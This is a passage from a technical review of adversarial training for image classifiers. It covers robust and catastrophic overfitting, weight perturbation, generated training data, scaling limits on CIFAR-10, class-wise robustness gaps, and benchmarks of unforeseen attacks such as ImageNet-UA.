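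The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it raises robust accuracy by about 8 points, nearly as much as TRADES gained over PGD training in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Rice and colleagues tested an early-stopped PGD-trained network against the same 20-step attack and measured 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they ran the TRADES code to the end instead of stopping early, robust accuracy fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%.

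Picking the best epoch by its test accuracy slightly inflates the result, so they also picked one using 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18, the epoch chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on that set.

The usual treatments for overfitting did worse on this network. Rice and colleagues tried two penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). With the best setting for each, accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only made the decline smoother. Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still fell between those points.

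### Perturbing the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, examined the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. After 200 epochs of PGD training, their ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. They moved the network's weights a short distance in a random direction and measured how much the loss on attacked images rose. The move hardly changed the loss before test accuracy peaked, but raised it more and more steeply afterwards, as the gap grew.

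Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), therefore attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v \in V} \rho(\theta + v).$$

Here $\rho$ is the adversarial loss from PGD training, and $V$ limits the change in each layer's weights to a small fraction of their size, such as 0.5%. One update works like this:

1. PGD finds the attacked images as usual.
2. A single gradient step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss averaged over the batch.
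3. The trainer computes the gradient at the moved weights, moves the weights back, and applies the update there.

This adds about 8% to the training time. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. With a slightly different limit on the weights, it raised the best accuracy during training from 52.8% to 55.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, as *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also concludes, but a gain of 2 or 3 points over early stopping remains. Larger perturbations hurt, probably because the network uses capacity to resist them.

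Wu and colleagues also ran all three standard methods on WRN-34-10, taking the best epoch in each case:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

On RobustBench, TRADES leads the older PGD-trained network by 9 points in robust accuracy. Here it leads by only half a point, and PGD training has the higher clean accuracy. MART leads under 20-step PGD but comes last under AutoAttack. Schwinn and colleagues saw the same weakness in MART when they replaced the cross-entropy loss in their attack. The choice among the three losses seems to affect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 less than when training is stopped.

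### Why robust overfitting happens

When the loss stays flat as the weights change, the gap between training and test accuracy tends to be small, but flatness doesn't guarantee high test accuracy. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, but not the highest test accuracy, because it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%. They also cite a bound on the error on new data, in which the key term is the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights. Training against random changes targets that term directly, but in their experiments it left test accuracy about the same or lowered it, so the bound doesn't explain why AWP works.

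*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains robust overfitting differently, through features that help to recognise several classes at once, as wheels do for cars and trucks. The paper finds that a network learns such features early in training and gradually forgets them as robust overfitting sets in.

In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found robust overfitting in several newer methods, along with large swings in robust accuracy early in training. In a small artificial example, the swings coincided with sudden shifts of the decision boundary. After each epoch, their method replaces the parameters with a weighted average of the old and new ones, and it increases the weight on the old ones as training continues. They prove that this keeps the network's predictions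 close to those of the previous epoch. This explains why robust accuracy declines more slowly, but not why it declines at all.

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from adding training images, which can make robust overfitting disappear.

### Extra images

Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled photographs, then added them to CIFAR-10 for PGD training. The best robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose to 59.8%, 6.5 points above early stopping alone. Accuracy still varied a lot from epoch to epoch with the extra photographs, so they needed early stopping as well. None of the other remedies they tried significantly improved on early stopping.

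Collecting more photographs isn't always possible. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used images from a diffusion model instead, which is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained WRN-28-10 with the TRADES loss for 400 epochs and changed only the number of generated images available. Every epoch had the same number of training examples, so the extra images took no extra training time. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

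| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappeared. Robust accuracy improved without lowering clean accuracy, which rose from a best of 84.55% to 91.13% with a million images. Across five runs with a million images, robust accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points.

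Using more than 500,000 generated images raised accuracy only slightly at this length of training, but longer training began to help. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best accuracy by more than a point.

The quality of the generated images also matters. Wang and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Using a million generated images gave 57.8% robust accuracy when their FID was 35.5 and 63.4% when it was 1.8.

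For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it added no new photographs. Much of the benefit may come from the classifier no longer seeing the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, which makes them harder to memorise. New information also helps. On Tiny ImageNet, images from a generator trained only on that dataset gave 23.4% robust accuracy, while images from one trained on the much larger ImageNet gave 31.3%. Both runs used the same network, number of images and length of training, but the second used a larger share of generated images.

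Extra data also weakens the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that TRADES was designed to manage. With a million generated images, increasing the penalty weight from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Increasing it to 8 lowered both.

A diffusion model can help in ways other than supplying training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training term that brings the classifier's internal representations closer to those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

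### One-step training and its sudden collapse

A training update with a single attack step takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, but the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made single-step training work by starting the step from a random point in the perturbation set and choosing the step size carefully.

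But the training was still prone to a sudden collapse that they named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Around epoch 13, its accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped sharply, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images.

Catastrophic overfitting is faster than robust overfitting, and it also removes the network's resistance to PGD on the training images, because the network has adapted to the weaker attack used in training. In robust overfitting, the network still resists PGD on those images but not on new ones. A trainer can therefore detect catastrophic overfitting by running PGD on a small batch of training images. Wong and colleagues used this check to stop training in time.

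Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the random start helps by making the changes smaller, rather than by making the attacks more varied. Smaller changes help because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε. With a random start, some values begin on the far side of the allowed interval and end up short of the limit. For a step of 1.25ε, the average squared change per value is about 0.79ε² if the start and the gradient's sign are independent, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is about 11% shorter.

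If this explanation is right, the random start should stop working as ε grows, and it does. At ε = 16/255, one-step training with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, while training on 10-step PGD gave 30.65%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the loss closer to linear. It encourages the gradient at the clean image and at a nearby altered version to point the same way. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) objects that remedies of this kind can take as long as multi-step training, which defeats the purpose. Cheaper ones change the attack itself:

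- N-FGSM, which Gui and colleagues describe in their review of earlier methods, uses a stronger perturbation and leaves out the projection back to the perturbation set.
- Another method in their review starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs.
- *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sets the step size separately for each training image.

Researchers are still studying why a network collapses so abruptly. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, where an attacker plants a pattern in the training images and the network learns to associate it with a class. They found universal patterns in collapsed networks that distinguish one class from another. This fits the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had seen, where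 the network infers the label from the attack. Zhao and colleagues borrow remedies from backdoor research, such as fine-tuning the collapsed network or restraining unusually large weights.

### How far more computing power can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more generated images would eventually solve the robustness problem on CIFAR-10. They measure the computation for a training update in forward passes through the network. An ordinary update takes about 3. An update with TRADES and a 10-step attack takes 27, nine times as many, and 21 of those are used to find the attacked images.

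They trained residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. The training settings were otherwise nearly the same, apart from the learning rate and batch size, which they adjusted to the amount of data. They then fitted a formula to the resulting test losses:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E.$$

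$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second shrinks as $D$ grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID, so worse images give a higher loss.

The fit first found the main constants from 40 runs with the best image generator, then the effect of image quality from runs with three other sets of images. It predicted the losses well on two sets of images left out of the fitting. For high-quality images, it implies that network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate.

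Following that advice raised robust accuracy. The best earlier network, from Wang and colleagues, had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of only 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Their largest run used more computation and reached 73.71%, the top result on RobustBench.

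The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is a very long extrapolation, since the study's largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, so a better method could change both the ceiling and the computation needed to reach it.

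### When the attack changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues then investigated why accuracy might level off below 100%. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and asked three members of their team to classify the attacked versions, then the clean ones. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

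An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people got the original label right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Of these, 61% no longer showed anything clearly. In the other 39%, the network and most of the people agreed on the same "wrong" class. For example, an image labelled "horse" may have come to look like some other animal, so a classifier that names that animal is marked wrong.

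When an attack on a highly robust network changes CIFAR-10 test images by 8/255, about 7% of them no longer belong to their original class, although researchers usually assume that a change of this size leaves the true class alone. Attacks on less robust networks probably do this less often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one.

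If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the study is small, the attack targeted the network rather than the people, and the match could be partly due to chance.

Invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. Removing them from the test raises its accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Of the images that fooled the network, 1,902, or nearly three quarters, were still recognisable under the study's rule.

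### Network size, architecture and ImageNet

A larger network raises robust accuracy, but by less than extra data does. When Wang and colleagues replaced WRN-28-10 with the deeper and wider WRN-70-16, and kept the million generated images, batch size and number of epochs the same, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.35% to 65.54%. Adding the million images to the smaller network had raised accuracy by 9 points. Changes to the network's design have had smaller effects in this setting. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a modified residual network that improved on the 70.69% record by only 0.4 points.

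Most of these comparisons involve convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Liu and colleagues report that averaging parameters between epochs makes both kinds of network more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open whether the scaling law carries over to vision transformers on ImageNet.

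Robust accuracy remains much harder to achieve on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) trained a standard ResNet-50 for ten more epochs on PGD attacks with ε = 0.03, close to 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.8%, while accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 5.9% to 29.7%. This robust accuracy is far better than Kurakin and colleagues managed with iterative attacks in 2016, but the network still misclassifies most attacked images, and AutoAttack would probably find more errors.

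### Differences between classes

PGD training, TRADES and MART all minimise an average over the training images, which can hide large differences between classes. A network with 50% robust accuracy on every class has the same average robust accuracy as one with 80% on half the classes and 20% on the rest. In a study by Benz and colleagues, cited in *GF-Score* (2026), robust accuracy varied by more than 30 points between classes.

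*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) suggests that some classes are less robust because they resemble other classes more closely. Cats look more like dogs, birds and deer than like cars and trucks, so an attacker can get a cat misclassified as one of those animals with a smaller change to the image. If so, the gaps in robust accuracy between classes should grow with the perturbation budget, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites evidence that training with a larger budget does widen them.

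Amerehi and Healy measured the effect across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The spread is the standard deviation of the error rates between classes:

| Training | Clean error | Spread | Error under PGD | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.9% | 15.7 | 94.1% | 4.7 |
| PGD training | 32.2% | 17.8 | 70.3% | 15.8 |
| PGD training with extra labels | 26.7% | 16.8 | 32.7% | 15.3 |

Under attack, the standard network's accuracy has a small spread across classes only because it misclassifies nearly every image. Clean images give a fairer comparison. On those, the standard network's accuracy already varied widely between classes, and PGD training increased the spread by about 2 points.

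The third network also had to predict which alteration an image had undergone. Its results look too good, since attacks raised its error by only 6 points, compared with 38 for normal PGD training. Amerehi and Healy tested it only with PGD, and gradient masking could produce the same pattern, so the result needs testing with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack.

Other remedies change the training objective. Some give more weight to the classes with the lowest robust accuracy, and others vary the attack strength by class or penalise variation between classes. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, one method that sets the training configuration separately for each class improved performance on the worst class and kept average performance about the same.

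Most of the effects measured here come from one benchmark, CIFAR-10, and one threat model, ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The experiments with other norms don't widen the protection of any single network. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained separate networks on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and tested each against its own norm. Their best robust accuracies were 70.69% for ℓ∞ and 84.86% for ℓ2 with a budget of 128/255, but neither measures how the ℓ∞ network would do against ℓ2 attacks.

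## Tests with attacks that training did not include

A network's accuracy under the attack it trained on is a poor predictor of how it handles other changes. To find out how far the protection extends, researchers test the network on held-out attacks, which were not used in training. These range from the training attack with a slightly larger budget to warped images and simulated snow.

### The shapes of the perturbation sets

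For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 defines a box whose corners are a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the centre. An ℓ2 budget defines a ball, commonly with a radius of 0.5. The box's corners are more than three times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, but the ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

The ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ box of 8/255 only if its radius is at most 0.031, and it contains the whole box only if its radius is at least 1.74. At any radius in between, each set includes changes that the other excludes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change 254 of the image's 3,072 values by the full 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255.

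Two linear classifiers show what this means for robustness. One gives a single pixel value a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The other gives every value the same weight, 0.018. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1. The table gives each classifier's margin on one image:

| Classifier | Clean | Worst case, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Worst case, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
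| All values | 0.80 | −0.94 | 0.30 |

The one-value classifier withstands the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ2 attack, while the all-values classifier withstands only the ℓ2 attack. Training on ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours concentrating weight on a few input values. This concentration gives no extra protection against ℓ2 attacks if the weight vector's Euclidean length stays the same.

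*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose perturbation set strictly contains the set assumed in training. A larger budget in the same norm fits this definition. An ℓ2 ball that only partly overlaps the box used in training also fits if the attacker can choose from either set. In both cases the worst-case loss cannot be lower than under the perturbations assumed in training, so robust accuracy under those perturbations is an upper bound on robust accuracy against the unforeseen adversary. The gap between the two depends on the network and has to be measured experimentally.

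### Larger budgets

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 did equally well or better at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, tried to remedy this by training the same network design with a larger budget. Training at ε = 0.3 gave 98.16% clean accuracy and 91.14% accuracy under PGD. Training at ε = 0.4 gave 11.35% for both. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are 1s, so the network had almost certainly learned to classify every image as a 1.

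Mądry and colleagues point out that no training could succeed above ε = 0.5, because an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. This doesn't explain the failure at 0.4, where training may have got stuck.

On CIFAR-10 the protection fades more gradually. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks with different ℓ∞ budgets and tested each at every budget with 20-step PGD. The last two rows show TRADES and MART with penalty weights of 2 and 5:

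| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| TRADES | 81.92% | 78.00% | 73.51% | 62.89% | 41.50% |
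| MART | 80.92% | 77.36% | 73.46% | 64.57% | 44.85% |

At nearly every test budget, the best PGD-trained network is the one trained at that budget. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. Their results also support the milder conclusion that some robustness carries over to larger budgets. Training at only 1/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 20.5%, and training at 4/255 gave most of the benefit of training at 8/255.

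The network trained at 4/255 lost accuracy gradually beyond its training budget. Its accuracy was 58.2% at 5/255, 50.6% at 6/255 and 43.3% at 7/255. This is a loss of about 7 points for each additional 1/255, almost the same rate as between 2/255 and 4/255. The sharp drop on MNIST is probably specific to that network, whose first layer works by thresholds fitted to the training budget.

Protection against larger perturbations also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained at 1/255 had only 7.2% accuracy against attacks at 8/255, compared with 36.8% for one trained at 8/255. As the attack budget grows, networks trained with TRADES and MART lose accuracy at about the same rate as those trained with PGD, so changing the loss does little to extend the protection.

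### Other norms

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their ℓ∞-trained networks with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. They described the MNIST network's accuracy as quite good at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to confuse a person on some digits. This looked like strong protection against attacks in a norm that training had not used.

Sharma and Chen disputed it within months. Their attack, EAD, looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

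$$c \cdot f(x + \delta) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ is low when the network misclassifies the image by a chosen margin. The ℓ1 term favours changing a few pixels a lot over changing many pixels a little. They ran the attack on three undefended networks of the same design, then transferred the resulting digits to the PGD-trained network.

With a medium margin, the attack fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 test digits. The successful changes had an average ℓ2 length of 4.19 and an average ℓ1 size of 34, as much as switching 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. With a small margin, the attack fooled the network on 39.9% of the digits with an average ℓ2 length of 2.64, and Sharma and Chen saw little visible distortion in those images. PGD examples with ε up to 0.3 didn't transfer to the defended network, so the protection held for the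 changes used in training.

These are averages over successful attacks, so they don't give an accuracy at exactly 4.5. But transferred examples should not do so much better than a white-box attack, so PGD in the ℓ2 norm had evidently missed many adversarial examples. The likely reason is the thresholds in the network's first layer. When a pixel value is well below a threshold, a small change to it doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero even though a large change would matter. In 2018, Schott and colleagues also disputed the ℓ2 result in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*.

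On larger images, robustness does carry over between norms. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used five types of attack (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG and elastic), each at six or seven sizes, and tested every network against all 32 combinations. Each test attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack.

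One study compared ℓ2 training with budgets from 300 to 4,800 against ℓ∞ training with budgets from 1 to 16, all on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained ones under ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate under all the other attacks tested.

Geometry partly explains this. These images have 150,528 values, so changing every value by one level produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 388. An ℓ2 budget of 4,800 therefore allows any change of up to 12.4 levels per value, and the smaller ℓ2 budgets have the same ratio to their ℓ∞ counterparts. As a result, ℓ2 training covered most of the ℓ∞ box, while ℓ∞ training covered only a small part of the ℓ2 ball.

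### Rotations, shifts and warps

Moving an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can change its pixel values a lot. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a vertical edge from top to bottom, with black on one side and white on the other. A shift of one pixel turns 32 pixels from black to white. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 norm of 9.8, nearly 20 times a budget of 0.5.

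Norm-bounded training does not search over rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that small rotations and shifts fool ℓ∞-trained networks, as Kang and colleagues note. An attacker needs no gradient to find them, because a rotation and a shift together have only three settings (one angle and two distances) and the attacker can try many combinations.

The elastic attack is more flexible because it moves each part of the image separately. It gives every pixel a small displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and uses PGD to find the most harmful ones within a limit.

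Kang and colleagues found that training on elastic attacks gave little protection against the other four attack types. Once the training limit reached 4, more elastic training generally improved accuracy against large warps but lowered it against every other attack.

### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Defenders may train on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and the test uses six others: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The JPEG attack applies PGD to the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, rather than to pixels. The fog and snow attacks adjust simulated weather to cause as many errors as possible, and the Gabor attack does the same with an overlay of patterned noise.

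Comparing attacks of different kinds requires comparable strengths, and a snowflake's brightness has no natural equivalent in pixel levels. The researchers calibrated each attack against networks trained on that same attack:

1. The smallest size is the largest one at which such a network does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images (within 3 points of 87%).
2. The largest size is the smallest one that lowers such a network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
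3. From a series of doubling sizes between these limits, they chose the six whose accuracies came closest to those for the ℓ∞ attack.

A network's score against attack $A$ is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the network's accuracy at size $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained on attack $A$. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ATA values average 60.5%, so an ordinary network's score of 7.3 means an average accuracy of about 4.4%. A network with a score of 100 would, on average, match the best networks trained on the test attack itself.

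The table gives the main results for ResNet-50, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

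Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 32 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks but lowered the score against held-out attacks by 10 points. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen only the improvement. Among networks with about 84% clean accuracy, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training did equally well against held-out attacks, and ℓ2 training did better only at larger budgets.

ℓ2 training more than tripled the mean score and improved the results against every held-out attack except fog, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks is a harsh summary of these figures. Still, the networks had only about half the accuracy that training on the test attack would have given. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

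Methods that don't use attacks in training also helped, but less. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2. A larger network trained on about a billion images scored 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design trained on ordinary data. Neither method lowered clean accuracy.

### The larger version of the benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023, in a revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Each of the 19 attacks in the new version is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and returns an altered image. The budget limits the norm of the settings instead of the change in the pixels, and PGD searches for the settings that raise the model's loss the most.

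Eight core attacks make up the score, which is the plain average of a network's accuracies at medium strength. Results on the full ImageNet for ResNet-50 were as follows:

| Attack | What it does to the image | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained, 8/255 | ℓ2-trained, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the compressed frequency values | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Warps it | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
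| Glitch | Shifts the colours in horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | Makes blocks of it coarser | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Overlays patterned noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both kinds of adversarial training improved accuracy against all eight attacks, none of which the networks had trained on. But even the better average accuracy against them was far below the networks' clean accuracies of 54.5% and 56.1%, and the training gave almost no protection against the kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks.

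People can still recognise most of the altered images. In a multiple-choice test, they classified 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones. Their accuracy was lowest on the glitch attack, at 80.2%. Nearly all the network's failures are therefore classification errors rather than the result of changes to what the picture shows.

The 11 remaining attacks include a fog attack, a colour attack that runs PGD on hue, saturation and brightness, and a blur attack that varies the amount of blurring across the image. Kaufmann and colleagues set these aside for tuning defences and for fuller tests, so the headline scores don't measure robustness to fog, blur or a direct attack on colour.

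The protection extends further on CIFAR-10, where ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised average accuracy to 41.5%, from 7.4% with ordinary training. TRADES with the same budget reached 41.4%. Adding PixMix, an image-mixing method, to TRADES raised this to 47.4%, although PixMix alone reached only 15.0%. In another test, with networks trained on 50 million generated images, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training reached almost the same accuracy, at 51.5% and 51.2%.

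### Which changes the protection covers

Some large networks with no adversarial training scored higher on ImageNet-UA than the robust ResNet-50s. Swin-base, a vision transformer, averaged 15.2%. Part of the difference comes from network design, so it is fairer to compare these networks with an adversarially trained one of similar size. ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, averaged 22.3% after ℓ∞ training at 4/255, while a ConvNeXt of about the same size averaged 9.7% without adversarial training.

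The averages conceal opposite results for different attacks:

| Attack | Swin-base, ordinary | ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Snow | 4.3% | 30.2% |
| Wood | 24.6% | 47.9% |
| Pixel | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Glitch | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| Elastic | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| Gabor | 32.0% | 12.8% |

The robust network has its largest lead under the JPEG attack, which, like an ℓ∞ attack, can make many small changes throughout the image. It does worse when an attack warps the picture or covers it with bold shapes. The two designs differ in more than their training, so the smaller gaps may mean little. But the pattern fits the other results, in which protection carries over best to changes that resemble those used in training and can be absent or even negative for very different ones.

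### How test design changes the verdict

The conclusion depends heavily on whether anyone is choosing the distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks both with random settings and with settings optimised by PGD:

| ResNet-50 | Clean | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2-trained | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

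The ordinary network is the most accurate by a wide margin under random snow and warps, but the least accurate when these are optimised. Its advantage under random distortion comes from its higher clean accuracy. It keeps 73% of that accuracy, about the same share as the ℓ∞-trained network (74%) and the ℓ2-trained one (77%). Adversarial training therefore did not make the networks more fragile under random distortion, but it lowered their clean accuracy, which is a disadvantage when nobody is attacking.

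The attacker's knowledge of the network also affects accuracy. Optimised white-box attacks lowered the average accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, an undefended network, from 82.1% on clean images to 12.2%. When the researchers instead optimised the attacks on a ResNet-50 and used the resulting images on ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, its accuracy was 67.7%, not far below the 74.7% it had under random settings.

The attack sizes used in a test can make protection appear to transfer to a new attack, or hide that it does. In their 2019 benchmark paper, Kang and colleagues describe an ℓ2-trained network that resists small elastic warps well but fails against large ones, so a test with only small warps would suggest that the protection carries over. In their study of transfer, they deliberately used a mismatched range of sizes, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were in the full results.

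The choice of attacks matters just as much. The ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks beat its ℓ∞-trained counterpart by 3.9 points on average, but the whole lead comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.4% for ℓ∞ training and 10.2% for ℓ2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline partly because of this lead. However, not all ℓ∞-trained networks are weak against JPEG attacks, since ConvNeXt-base kept 39.0%.

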